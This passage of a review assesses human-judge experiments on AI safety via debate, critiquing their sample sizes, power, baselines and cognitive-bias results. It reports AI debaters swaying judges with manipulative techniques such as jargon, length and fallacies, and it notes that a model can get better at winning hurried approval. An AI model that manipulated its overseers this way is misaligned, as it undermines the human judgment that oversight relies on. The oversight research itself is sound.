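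A hurried reviewer's approval can therefore become less informative as a model gets better at winning it. The size of the effect depends on the time limit, the evaluators and the models, so the 24- and 18-point figures do not predict how large it would be for other systems.

### Larger samples in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have recruited more people, mostly from Prolific, and used tasks other than hidden stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims. They judged 448 debate sessions, an average of 8.8 each, which implies about 51 people. According to the paper's abstract, debate beat consultancy by 4% to 10% on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. It helped people with mainstream views most.

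*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports judgments from 507 people, who each saw one debate or consultancy. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played the experts. Participants answered before and after the exchange, and about half started with a false general belief about the topic.

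The headline result is that accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate (p = .028), compared with a change from 51% to 49% after a consultancy. This result is weaker than it looks. The percentages imply that the debate group had 92 people, and 58% accuracy in a group that size is not significantly better than guessing. The group also started unusually low, so even random answers would have raised its accuracy to about 50%.

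Two other groups read debates in the same way before discussing them. Including them brings the total to 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 59% (interval 53% to 64%), so debate does seem to have left people more accurate than chance. Final accuracy was about 10 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but only 80 people had a consultancy, and the interval for the difference is −2 to 22 points.

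| Study | Who judged | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | At most 19 students and researchers | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 trained judges | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | About 51 people in the COVID-19 debates | 4 to 10 points higher | |
| Carro and colleagues, groups combined | 324 and 80 online workers | 59% | 49% |

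The similar gaps are better evidence than any one of these studies, because the topics, judges and experts differ. Accuracy in the last row is probably lower because the online workers had no verified quotations or training as judges, and each saw only one debate. Nobody has varied these conditions separately, so it is unclear which matters most.

Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of several judges, as the UK AI Security Institute had suggested for debate. Groups whose votes were weighted by confidence were right 65% of the time after reading the debates, up from 46% before. Discussion among people did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before it and 62% after. Judging by the percentages, there were only 72 voting groups, so the advantage of voting over a single judge is still uncertain.

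Other researchers have replaced human judges with language models, which makes much larger tests affordable, but the results may not apply to people. In the same 2026 study, accuracy fell from 85% to 79% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged the debates without any instructed beliefs, though this change could be due to chance. Most other models gained little.

### Slanted rhetoric and four stories

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style can sway a judge. In a preregistered study, 369 people each read one AI-written debate about who had committed a crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a manipulative technique, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The side accusing the true culprit used the technique in half of these debates, and the other side used it in the rest.

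The techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 points (interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four individual techniques were all between 7 and 11 points, though none was significant by itself. Only 30% of people correctly identified the side that used the techniques. Those people chose that side less often than others did (48% against 63%), but this may be partly because people who already disagreed with an argument were quicker to call it manipulative.

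The 68 debates came from four stories, and the interval accounts only for variation between people. If the effect varies between stories with a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error rises from 2.9 to 4.9 and the interval includes zero. The researchers also kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the estimate applies to rhetoric chosen because it was likely to persuade.

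A second finding depends even more on the stories. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the true culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each story used only one speaking order, so this compares one pair of stories with another, and what Liu and colleagues call a substantial order effect could come from the plots. Running each story in both orders would show whether order or plot was responsible.

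The two figures also imply that judges were right only about 52% of the time overall. The team deliberately made the task hard by picking innocent suspects whom many readers of the stories had thought guilty. The experiment had no group that judged without seeing a debate, so it can't show whether debate helped.

### Standards for human comparisons

A *human baseline* is a score that people achieve under stated conditions. Researchers compare an AI system or a form of assistance against it. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in evaluations of AI models and argued that they need more rigour and openness. They also provided recommendations and a reporting checklist.

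*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, covers similar details. Reports should state how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them, how they scored and under what conditions. If there is no human comparison, the report should explain why.

The debate studies do well on these basic points. They report the number of participants, the recruitment method and the incentives or instructions, and both 2026 teams released their data. They are less consistent in their choice of baseline. Khan and colleagues measured accuracy without an expert, which was 60%, above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues used each person's earlier answer. Michael and colleagues recorded judges' starting probabilities, which were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates.

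Small samples remain the main weakness. Carro and colleagues did a power analysis, but they assumed a medium effect (f = 0.25) and arrived at 20 people per cell. With 92 people after a debate and 80 after a consultancy, they could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 21 points between the two groups, twice the gap earlier studies had found.

### The case for small early studies

Researchers can reasonably defend small samples at this stage. Nobody knew in 2022 which forms of help were worth testing, and a large trial of one-round arguments would have been a waste. Small studies also show how a method fails. Michael and colleagues read transcripts and found that judges had ended a quarter of the wrongly decided debates after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Requiring another round would be easy to test. Their project took nearly a year from the first pilots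 to the final results, even with only 19 participants.

Pilots can also lead researchers to stop a bad experiment early. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to have people with no programming experience judge debates about computer code. After two pilots, the team dropped the project in that form, chiefly because the AI models argued too poorly for wrong answers to easy questions. Judges would have seen through such weak arguments easily, so continuing would have made debate look more effective than it is.

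Researchers in this field also publish their failures. Parrish and colleagues put their null results in their titles, and the code-debate team explained why it had stopped. Selective publication has therefore probably inflated these findings less than it has inflated findings about trust in robots.

The defence justifies using a small study to choose what to test next, but not treating its estimate as settled. The ten-point advantage has now appeared often enough to justify a proper test. Suppose debate raises accuracy from 74% to 84% and its benefit varies between judges by 10 points, as in the calculation above. If each judge decides eight debates and eight consultancies, 80% power requires about 40 judges, or 640 judgments. A single team could run this study, though it would need many stories and more than a handful of debaters for the result to apply to other stories and debaters.
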